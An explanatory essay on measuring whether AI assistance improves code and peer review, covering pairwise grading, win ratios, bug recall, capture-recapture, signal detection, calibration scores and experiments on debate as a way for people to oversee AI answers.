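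The correction requires the graders' accuracy, which their rate of agreement helps estimate. Two graders who each have accuracy *a* and make independent mistakes agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which is 68% when *a* is 80%. In *ActReview* (2026), which trained a model to write peer reviews, people and AI graders agreed on about 80% to 83% of overall comparisons. If they were equally accurate, their mistakes were independent and there were no ties, that would imply an accuracy of around 89%.

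Graders' mistakes often aren't independent. Two graders who both like confident prose will agree when both are wrong, which makes them look more accurate than they are. A shared taste also shifts the win rate toward whichever arm suits it, rather than toward 50%, and can produce a high win rate where there is no real difference.

Length is the most worrying example, because assistance tends to produce longer reviews. In the CriticGPT study, contractors made fewer comments when they worked without the critic. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a randomised trial of this bias at NeurIPS 2022, a large AI conference. The experimenters padded ten reviews with words that added nothing, then collected ratings from 458 people who had reviewed other papers or overseen their review. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) summarises the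 result as longer reviews getting higher ratings even when they contained the same information. Authors were also more likely to call a review helpful if it recommended accepting their paper, which is a good reason not to let the engineer who wrote a code change grade the reviews of it.

Removing the effect of length altogether would be a mistake, since a longer review may contain more real findings. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented problems. They told graders to favour conciseness. *Reviser* (2026), a study of a model that edits text, cut both texts in a comparison to the same length. That is reasonable for prose, but cutting a review could delete the comment that found the bug. An experimenter could instead compare only reviews of similar length, or add some padded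 reviews to measure how much graders reward padding.

The order in which a grader sees the two texts can also affect its verdict. One of the graders in *Reviser*, a small open model, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 76% to 84% of prompts. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, did so on 93% to 99%. *Reviser* had every pair judged in both orders and counted a split verdict as a tie.

Another weakness of Elo ratings is that they assume preferences fall into a single order. Suppose three graders compare critiques A, B and C. The first cares most about finding the bug and ranks them A, B, C. The second cares most about avoiding false claims and ranks them B, C, A. The third cares most about brevity and ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Elo model gives all three critiques the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair,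 but one critique in each pair actually wins 67% of the time.

Graders in the CriticGPT study scored four critiques on one scale, which rules out cycles in any one grader's preferences. Pooling preferences across graders could still produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This can't happen with two arms, but experiments with three or more should publish head-to-head win rates alongside the ratings.

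### The win ratio in clinical trials

Cardiologists also compare pairs, but their pairs are patients and a fixed rule picks the winner. In a heart failure example from *The win ratio*, Wang, Ariti and colleagues (2011) match each patient on the new treatment with a control patient at similar risk. The patient known to have died of cardiovascular disease first loses. If that isn't known, the patient known to have been hospitalized for heart failure first loses. Otherwise, the pair is tied. The win ratio is the new treatment's wins divided by its losses. Researchers can also skip the matching and compare every treated patient with every control.

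The win ratio excludes ties, which can make a treatment look more impressive. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* gives the example of TRILUMINATE, a trial of a device for leaking heart valves, which had 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties, for a win ratio of 1.48. Adding half of the ties to each side gives the win odds, here 1.28, which corresponds to a win rate of 56%. The 30,625 pairs come from comparing each of 175 treated patients with each of 175 controls, so they contain far less information than 30,625 independent comparisons would.

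Counting ties can also make a large effect look small when most pairs are tied. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* reanalysed five heart trials, including IAMI, in which 88% of pairs were tied. Its win ratio was 1.40 and its win odds 1.04, with the same *p*-value of 0.04. Most patients in both arms had stayed well, and when deaths and heart attacks are rare, even a treatment that prevents a large share of them can't move the win odds far from 1. Code review has the same problem if most changes are clean and reviewers in both arms correctly pass them. Publishing the wins, losses and ties separately lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

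A fixed rule could also replace graders' preferences in review experiments that have reference answers. In the invented trial, suppose a review wins if its verdict is correct and the other review's is wrong. Comparing each of the 96 assisted reviews of buggy code with each of the 96 unassisted ones gives 9,216 pairs. The assisted review finds its bug while the other misses in 60 × 48 = 2,880 pairs, and the reverse happens in 36 × 48 = 1,728. The win ratio is 1.67, but the win rate, counting each tie as half a win, is 56.25%, which is 50% plus half of the 12.5-point rise in recall. On clean code, extra false alarms reduce the assisted arm's win rate to 43.75%, so the average over both kinds of code is 50%.

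Clinical rules usually compare pairs on a less important outcome when they tie on the main one. If the company broke ties by review time, speed would decide 59% of all pairs, and the assisted arm would probably win overall just because its reviews were faster.

### AI reviews against human reviews

Pairwise comparison is now cheap because models can do the grading. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) used GPT-5.5 to grade 134 pairs of reviews of draft academic papers. Each pair had one review by Claude Opus 4.8 and one by an expert paid by a Harvard service that gives authors feedback before they submit to a journal. They chose GPT-5.5 because it comes from a different developer than Claude. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

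This compares AI alone with people alone, so it has no assisted arm. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned assistance to reviewers at a large AI conference. A model gave some reviewers feedback on the reviews they had just submitted, and they could use or ignore it. The others got no feedback.

In King and Worthington's main comparison, where Claude could search the web, Claude's review won 132 of the 134 pairs and the human review won none. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the verdict in the other two changed with the order of the reviews. Counting those two as ties gives Claude a win rate of 99.3%, or a lead of about 850 Elo points. Elo figures are unstable when the win rate is this close to 100%. If Claude had won one of the tied pairs, its lead would be about 970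 points, and if it had won both, the lead would be infinite.

Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors didn't know AI had written any of the reviews. If the 30 judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the AI win rate would be about 70% to 95%.

Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news article, emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time but with one another only 80% of the time. The difference is less striking than it sounds, because GPT-5.5 chose the AI review practically every time, so its agreement with the editors is just the share of AI reviews they chose (26 out of 30, or 87%). Two editors who each picked the AI review at random 87% of the time would agree with each other in 77% of cases. Kappa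 is a measure that corrects for this kind of chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *ActReview*, for instance, the 80% to 83% agreement between people and models corresponds to a kappa of 0.62 to 0.65.

King and Worthington did much to rule out bias in the grading. Sina reports that the AI reviews won all 44 pairs in which the two reviews were similar in length. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the human reviews in an AI style without changing their points, and the human reviews still never won. The rewriting matters because an AI grader may be able to tell which review is human even when the names are removed. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it.

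Neither GPT-5.5 nor the editors read the papers when they made these overall choices, so a review could have won by making impressive but false criticisms. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when King and Worthington later gave GPT-5.5 the full papers, it still chose the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

The researchers also had a model check individual claims in the reviews against the papers. It marked 152 of 956 claims in human reviews as wrong (15.9%), compared with 57 of 1,039 in AI reviews written without web access (5.5%). Sina adds that people rechecked 90 of these verdicts and agreed with 87. These error rates are stronger evidence than the win rate that the AI reviews were more accurate, because they don't depend on which review a grader liked. They don't show that the AI reviews' criticisms were more important.

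Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that a language model devised the criteria used to compare the reviews, and that the editors may not have known the papers' fields. A test in which expert scientists judged every point in a set of human and AI reviews gave a much closer result, though with a different model and different papers. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) reports that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This figure counts every tie as a win for the AI, so the usual formula would give a lower one if there were any ties.

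Both comparisons evaluate only the text of the reviews. The Harvard service is meant to help authors improve their drafts, but King and Worthington did not measure whether the revised papers were better.

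## Bug recall and false alarms

The company in the invented trial cares more about how many bugs reach its customers than about whose reviews graders prefer. To measure how many bugs reviewers catch, it needs a list of the bugs in the code. It can then calculate recall and the false alarm rate, which both rose with assistance. It can also calculate precision, the share of reports that are correct. If every mistaken report was about bug-free code, assistance lowered precision from 80% (48 of 60 reports) to 71% (60 of 84).

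Recall alone can make a reviewer that raises many false alarms look good. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on 114 pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one buggy, and showed the models one design at a time. GPT-4.1 accepted 1.8% of the buggy designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 3.5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 59% of the correct designs, while Haiku 5.5 rejected 2%.

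### What counts as finding a bug

Suppose an engineer reviewing the billing change writes "check this loop" in the right place but doesn't explain that the last customer never gets an invoice. Another engineer rightly rejects the change, but only because of a badly named variable. The company has to decide in advance whether each review counts as finding the bug.

The rule for counting a bug as found can change recall a lot. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), AI agents reviewed code changes with known bugs. Six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Crediting any comment on the right file would have raised recall by 24 percentage points. Scoring only the verdict can also mislead. In Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy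 designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) treat two reports as describing the same bug if fixing the underlying cause of either one would also fix the other. "Check this loop" probably fails under this rule, because it doesn't tell the code's author what to fix.

Graders can also give partial credit. *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (2025) scored models on whether they detected the bug, how deeply they reasoned about it and how good their suggested fix was. Partial credit uses more of the information in a review, but someone has to choose the weights. Half credit for the right location would favour an assistant that highlights suspicious lines without explaining them. Publishing the share of reviews that reached each level avoids the need for weights. Recall also needs to be reported by severity, since plain recall counts a misspelled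 label and a missing invoice equally.

Recall also depends on how many comments a reviewer may make. Claude Opus 5's top-ranked comment identified 48% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting a change, and its top ten identified 86%. Yang and colleagues count the top five comments in their main figures. Both arms of a trial need the same limit, or the assisted arm may have higher recall only because it lists more guesses.

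### Planted bugs

Planting bugs is the quickest way to get a list of known bugs, but planted bugs can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In the CriticGPT study, they were harder to find.

Mahmud found the opposite. For each of 42 hardware designs, he had a real bug, left by a language model trying to write the design correctly, and a planted bug that changed a single operator. The 12 reviewer models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Their rejections of the correct versions barely changed. Both studies can be right, because the contractors in the other study were trying to fool a critic, while a mechanical procedure made Mahmud's single-operator changes.

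Bugs can also be produced in more natural ways. *BugPilot* (2025) had coding agents do ordinary development work and kept the bugs they introduced by accident, which were harder for other agents than deliberately injected ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones. This is only weakly reassuring because the comparison set was itself a synthetic benchmark, and bugs that look equally natural may not be equally hard to find.

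The company needs to know whether the assistant would help as much with natural bugs as with planted ones. If the assistant is good at spotting a flipped comparison but bad at noticing a missing case, a test using planted operator changes would overestimate its benefit. Including some natural bugs and reporting their results separately would reveal this difference.

### Bugs found later

A project's history is a source of natural bugs. Paina and colleagues listed 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 code repositories in January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had AI agents search the old code. The best configuration found 20.8% of the listed bugs, and at most 8.1% of any configuration's reports matched the list.

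Most of the other reports were correct. A panel of AI judges considered about 85% of the findings valid, and a person who graded a sample agreed with the panel on 93% of the cases it had decided. The list was very incomplete. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 of the old bugs within ten years.

An incomplete list can give a fair comparison between two arms if the missing bugs resemble the listed ones, but here they differ. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes, while failures to handle a supported kind of input made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. If the company scored its trial against a list like this, engineers who adopted an AI assistant's correct suggestions would often be marked down for false alarms. Graders should check every reported bug that isn't on the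 list, without knowing which arm it came from.

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Half of the bugs came from review comments that had led the author to fix the code before the project accepted it. For the other half, the researchers started from later repairs, found the earlier change that had last touched the repaired lines, and had a model check whether that change had introduced the bug. When they examined 40 entries by hand, 37 were real bugs that a reviewer could have detected.

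Claude Opus 5's top five comments caught 71.9% of the benchmark's bugs. Human reviewers had caught 50%, because the benchmark has equal numbers of bugs they caught and bugs they missed. Yang and colleagues report that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%, which is the 50% that people caught plus the 64.2% of the other half that the model caught. This assumes that people would act on every correct comment and still catch everything they caught alone, which an experiment with assisted reviewers would have to test. The benchmark provides no false alarm rate because every change in it contains a bug.

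The benchmark is more informative about which changes defeat the agents. Yang and colleagues estimated how the odds of catching a bug, meaning the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it, varied with features of the change:

| Feature | Odds of catching the bug multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Change is larger by one standard deviation (log scale) | 0.59 |
| Each additional kind of file changed, such as tests or settings | 0.80 |
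| Change fixes a bug, compared with adding a feature | 0.52 |
| Bug is visible in the changed lines themselves | 2.62 |
| Bug is severe | 1.91 |

An agent that would catch a bug 60% of the time in a new feature, for example, would catch it about 44% of the time in an otherwise similar bug fix. The researchers suggest that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

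Agents' recall was as much as 25.5 points lower on 800 changes from two large private repositories than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. A company that tests an assistant on small, self-contained changes could easily overestimate how much it would help with the rest of its code.

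### Expert panels

Experts can also examine the items and agree on a list of bugs, but they make mistakes too. Paina and colleagues had an AI agent and a person separately check 100 entries in their bug list. The agent rejected 17 and the person 12, but only 6 were rejected by both.

A whole panel can also miss an error. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos on ten qualities, including factual accuracy. One video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but an AI judge detected the error.

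Letting the AI contribute to the reference answers would catch such errors, but it also biases them toward the AI. In Dong and colleagues' study, one researcher set the reference scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. After experts saw the AI's ratings, their average error fell by 0.14 points on a five-point scale when measured against these scores, but by 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against reference scores calculated only from the experts' unaided ratings.

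### Estimating the bugs nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates how many bugs are missing from a list. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and count how many animals in the next catch are marked. In code review, each reviewer's findings serve as one catch.

Suppose two of the company's engineers independently review a large module. One finds 12 bugs and the other finds 10, and 6 bugs are on both lists. The second engineer found 6 of the first engineer's 12, which suggests a recall of about 50%. If so, the 10 bugs the second engineer found are half of the total, and the module has about 20. In general,

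estimated total = (first reviewer's bugs × second reviewer's bugs) / bugs found by both

The two engineers found 16 different bugs, so about 4 remain. Chapman's correction works better with numbers this small. It adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, giving 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or 19.4. The standard error is about 3 by the formula in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), so the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 25, and its lower end is below the 16 bugs already found.

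The interval doesn't account for the method's main weakness, its assumption that all bugs are equally easy to find. Suppose the module has another 20 bugs so subtle that neither engineer could find them. The engineers would still find 12 and 10 bugs, with 6 in common, so the estimate would still be 20 although the true total would be 40.

Less extreme differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low, because both reviewers tend to find the same easy bugs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), for example, two AI reviews found 56 and 64 of 150 known errors, with 35 in common. The formula gives a total of 102, which would leave 17 errors unfound, but 65 remained.

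Studies of human inspectors reached similar conclusions. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated code inspections and recommended Chapman's version for two people. But when the inspectors were least likely to find the same bugs, its typical estimate was less than half the true number. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used data from real inspections and found no satisfactory formula for fewer than four inspectors. For larger groups, they recommended a formula that allows some bugs to be harder to find than others.

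More reviews don't correct an estimate made with the wrong formula. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times on the same code and collected 7,472 different findings. A model in which every finding was equally likely to turn up estimated the total at 7,577, which would mean the runs had already found almost everything. Yet the last five runs added nearly 1,800 new findings. The data fit much better with a model in which some findings recur in most runs and the supply of rare ones is unlimited. Since code has only a finite number of bugs, the rare findings would eventually have to be mostly false.

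Capture-recapture is especially risky for comparing assisted with unassisted reviewers. Two engineers who read the same assistant's suggestions will find many of the same bugs, so the formula will give a low estimate of how many they missed. Researchers should score both arms against the same list of bugs and use the estimate only as a warning that the list is too short.

### Ability and readiness to object

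Signal detection theory separates reviewers' ability to recognise buggy code from their willingness to report bugs. In this model, each change gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a bug. Buggy changes usually give more evidence than clean ones, but the amounts overlap. The reviewer reports a bug whenever the evidence exceeds a personal threshold.

The ability to tell buggy code from clean code, written *d*′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average evidence from each, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and a higher value means a reviewer who needs more evidence before objecting. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

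*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Here *H* is the share of buggy changes the reviewer objects to, and *F* is the false alarm rate. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 12.5% becomes −1.15.

| Invented trial | Unassisted arm | Assisted arm |
|---|---|---|
| *z*(recall) | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| *z*(false alarm rate) | −1.15 | −0.67 |
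| Ability, *d*′ | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Threshold, *c* | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The assistant made engineers more likely to object to code but no better at telling good code from bad. Assisted engineers found 62.5% of the bugs with a 25% false alarm rate. Under the model, if unassisted engineers had lowered their threshold for objecting until they reached the same false alarm rate, they would have found 68%. The company could perhaps have caught the extra bugs by asking its engineers to be stricter.

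The change in threshold is better supported than the fall in ability. If all the reviews were independent, the 95% interval for the change in *d*′ would run from −0.71 to 0.40, so the assistant may have made engineers somewhat better or considerably worse. The interval for the change in *c* would run from −0.67 to −0.12, which excludes zero.

These calculations use recall as *H*, the share of buggy changes to which reviewers objected. If some engineers missed the bug but objected to the change for another reason, their reviews would count toward *H* but not toward recall. Leaving them out of *H* would make *d*′ too low, because the analysis would count mistaken complaints about clean code but not about buggy code.

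Calculating *d*′ for each engineer is also difficult, because each reviews only four buggy changes per arm. An engineer who objects to all four has a share of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applied this correction to people guessing whether a teammate was an AI. With only four changes, the correction strongly affects the result.

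### Unequal spread and confidence ratings

The formulas assume that evidence from buggy changes is as spread out as evidence from clean ones. This is doubtful in code review, because some bugs are obvious and others leave almost no trace. If the evidence from buggy changes were about 1.5 times as spread out, the invented results would fit two groups with the same ability but different thresholds. If it were twice as spread out, the results would imply that the assisted engineers had greater ability.

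One recall figure and one false alarm rate per arm aren't enough to determine which assumption is right. The company would need to know how recall and false alarms change together as the same reviewers become more or less strict, which can be plotted as an ROC curve.

Confidence ratings can provide a curve of recall against false alarm rate without asking anyone to review the code again. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people compared two photographs and rated them from −3 (certain that they showed different people) to 3 (certain that they showed the same person). The researchers calculated both error rates at six cutoffs on this scale. The company's engineers could likewise rate how likely each change is to contain a bug. If the assisted arm's curve were higher throughout, the assisted engineers would be better at telling buggy code from clean code, whatever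 thresholds they used.

The area under an ROC curve summarises the curve as the chance that a randomly chosen buggy item gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Experts checking an AI judge

Dong and colleagues used such ratings to test whether their experts could tell when the AI judge was wrong. The experts first scored the videos alone. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

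If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as flagging an error, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. These rates give a *d*′ of about 1.1, close to that of the unassisted engineers in the invented trial, but the experts' threshold was higher. The area under the curve was 0.77. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

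Natural errors might be harder to catch than planted ones. The researchers discarded planted errors that experts could not verify from the video or did not clearly agree on. This makes the reference answers more reliable, but it removes errors that require outside knowledge, the kind of knowledge the experts lacked when they accepted the mistake about DNA.

The experts rarely revised their scores, changing 21% where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Keeping a score is often the right response to bad advice, so the low rate for planted errors isn't a failure in itself. But the experts were no more likely to revise when the AI was right, even though they agreed with it much more. Recording only final scores would have missed most of their ability to spot the AI's errors, and recording only agreement would have overstated how much that ability affected their decisions.

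### When bugs are rare

Suppose that only 5% of the company's ordinary changes are buggy, instead of half as in the trial, and that reviewers keep the same recall and false alarm rates:

| Per 1,000 ordinary changes | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, out of 50 | 25 | 31 |
| False alarms, out of 950 clean changes | 119 | 238 |
| Precision | 17% | 12% |

Assistance finds about 6 more bugs and causes about 119 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra bug. In the trial the ratio was 1 to 1. For any share of buggy changes *p*,

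extra false alarms per extra bug = (rise in false alarm rate / rise in recall) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

In the invented trial, bug recall and the false-alarm rate both rose by 12.5 points. With 95 clean changes for every 5 buggy ones, that means 19 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. Whether that is too many depends on how much work each false alarm takes to investigate.

These rates might change when bugs are rare, however. Engineers who rarely see a bug would probably become less willing to object, which would reduce both false alarms and recall. The company could test this with a realistic mix of changes, but if 5% of them had bugs, only about 19 of its 384 reviews would involve buggy code, too few to measure recall in either arm. It could instead run the main trial with bugs in half the changes and use a separate set of ordinary changes to check how often engineers object when bugs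 are rare.

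## Calibration of reviewers' confidence

Suppose an engineer at the company in the invented trial approves a code change. If the engineer is 95% sure that the code has no bug, the company might release it straight away. If the engineer is only 60% sure, someone else should probably check the code first. The company can only tell these cases apart if the engineer states a confidence, and the number is only useful if it matches how often the engineer is right. This match is called calibration, and reviewers are well calibrated at 80% if about 80% of the verdicts they give with that confidence are correct.

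An ROC curve only requires reviewers to rank changes by how suspicious they are, so any rating scale will do, but measuring calibration requires probabilities. For a yes-or-no verdict, the reviewer's stated probability of being correct should run from 50% to 100%, because a reviewer who thinks a verdict is probably wrong should give the opposite one.

### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score is the average squared distance between what reviewers said and what turned out to be true:

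Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability that the verdict is right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A verdict with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. On questions with two answers, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so reviewers who score above 0.25 would have done better by always saying 50%.

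Some papers add up the squared distances for both possible answers, as Glenn Brier did when he proposed the score in 1950. This doubles every score, so always saying 50% gives 0.50 instead of 0.25. A score of 0.30 is therefore quite good on the doubled scale but poor on the other.

The log score is the average logarithm of the probability that reviewers gave to the true answer. Higher scores are better. With base-2 logarithms, an answer of 50% scores −1, and a wrong verdict scores −3.3 at 90% confidence, −6.6 at 99%, and minus infinity at 100%. A single wrong verdict at 100% therefore makes an arm's average minus infinity, so experimenters may want to cap confidence at 99%.

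Both scores reward honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters can get their best expected score only by reporting what they actually believe. Suppose a reviewer believes that a verdict has a chance *q* of being right but says *p*. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

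The reviewer can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if *p* equals *q*. Without the squares, a reviewer who was 70% confident would expect a lower penalty for claiming to be certain (0.30) than for reporting 70% (0.42).

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. The experimenter sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. It is easy to interpret, since an ECE of 0.10 means that confidence was off by about 10 percentage points on average. But it doesn't reward reviewers for reporting their true confidence in each verdict. Reviewers who know they are right 70% of the time can report 70% for every verdict and get a perfect ECE of 0, without showing which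 verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

### More accurate, with a worse score

In another invented example, separate from the company's trial, unassisted reviewers report 60% confidence in every verdict and are right 60% of the time. Assisted reviewers report 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time.

| Invented example | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, saying 60% | 60% | 0.24 | −0.97 | 0 |
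| Assisted, saying 90% | 70% | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.20 |
| Assisted, if they had said 70% | 70% | 0.21 | −0.88 | 0 |

Assistance made reviewers more accurate, but their Brier score got worse and is no better than the score for always saying 50%. If the company sends every verdict below 80% confidence to a second engineer, it will double-check all of the unassisted verdicts and none of the assisted ones, although 30% of the assisted verdicts are wrong.

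To see what went wrong, it helps to split the Brier score into parts. Let *a* be overall accuracy and *a*ₖ the accuracy of the verdicts that share a stated confidence *p*ₖ. Averaging over all verdicts,

Brier score = average of (*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − average of (*a*ₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first part of the score is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates verdicts that are likely to be right from those that aren't. Higher discrimination is better because it lowers the score. The third part depends only on accuracy.

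In the example, each group uses a single confidence level, so discrimination is zero. Better accuracy lowers the third part from 0.24 to 0.21, but overconfidence adds (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04. The company could remove that 0.04 by reading "90%" as 70%, but such relabelling cannot create discrimination. If the assisted reviewers had instead said 90% for half of their verdicts and 50% for the rest, and been right at those rates, their accuracy would still be 70% but their Brier score would be 0.17.

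Relabelling also works on real people, but only partly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had more than 420 people answer questions on subjects from general knowledge to detecting deception. The researchers used 634 questions to learn how stated confidence related to accuracy, then adjusted the confidence ratings on another 952. ECE fell from 0.158 to 0.038, but the Brier score fell only from 0.253 to 0.222. The majority answers were right about half the time, so giving every one a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25. After the correction, people's confidence roughly matched their accuracy on average but still contained little information about which answers were right.

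### The trouble with ECE in small samples

Suppose 20 verdicts fall in the 70–80% confidence bin, and the reviewers' true accuracy in that bin is 75%. By chance, they could easily get 13 or 17 right instead of the expected 15. ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error, so these chance gaps add up across bins instead of cancelling out. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves that measured ECE is, on average, higher than the ECE that unlimited data would give with the same bins.

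The bias is large enough to matter in a trial like the company's. If perfectly calibrated reviewers spread 192 verdicts evenly between 50% and 100% confidence, their ECE would average about 0.05 with five bins and 0.07 with ten. With 50 verdicts and five bins, it would average about 0.10, so an arm with fewer reviews will tend to look worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, that the bias also shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Help that makes reviewers more accurate can therefore make them look better calibrated even when they aren't.

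Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real errors. If reviewers are right 99% of the time when they say 91%, and 91% of the time when they say 99%, a single 90–100% bin can show no error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that ECE can be too high or too low, depending on the sample size and the number of bins. Round numbers make this worse because many answers are close to a bin boundary. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a language model mostly gave confidences of 90, 95 and 100, and going from 10 to 20 bins changed its ECE by up to about 13%. Human reviewers probably tend to give round numbers too.

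*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proposes a corrected estimate of ECE, and *V-ECE* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't use bins. A simpler precaution is to simulate perfectly calibrated reviewers who give the same confidence ratings as the real ones, and measure the ECE they get by chance. The Brier score doesn't need bins or have this bias, so it is the safer main measure for a small trial.

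### Two debaters or one adviser

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), an early test of debate as a way to oversee AI, also measured calibration. The researchers recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from the student debate team. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a short story they had not read. In a debate, the judge heard from two people who had the story and could reveal short quotations. In a consultancy, the judge heard from only one, who argued for an assigned answer. In some sessions, GPT-4 argued in place of people.

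Judges gave a probability for each answer at every turn. The researchers ranked the judges by log score, minus 0.05 for each extra round, and showed them what they would score depending on which answer was right.

| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | ECE | Average score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
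| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Judges of human debates were the best calibrated, but even they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. Judges in all four settings were overconfident when they were 90–100% sure.

Human consultancy is a real example of good accuracy with a bad score. Before the penalty for length, judges averaged roughly −1.04, about what they would have got by reporting 50% confidence every time. If they had reported 74% every time, they would have averaged −0.83.

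Sample size explains little of the difference in ECE between human debate and human consultancy. By the same calculation as above, perfectly calibrated judges would have an ECE of about 0.06 with 154 sessions and 0.07 with 96. The lack of random assignment to the two settings is a bigger concern. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed the consultancy in June, and the participants changed in between. As in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, judges also learned the correct answer each time, which gave them a chance to correct their overconfidence.

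Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19, with GPT-4o as either the debaters or a single adviser. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical views. As in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants answered before receiving help and again afterwards. Each protocol produced 448 usable sessions.

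| Rahman and colleagues' experiment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

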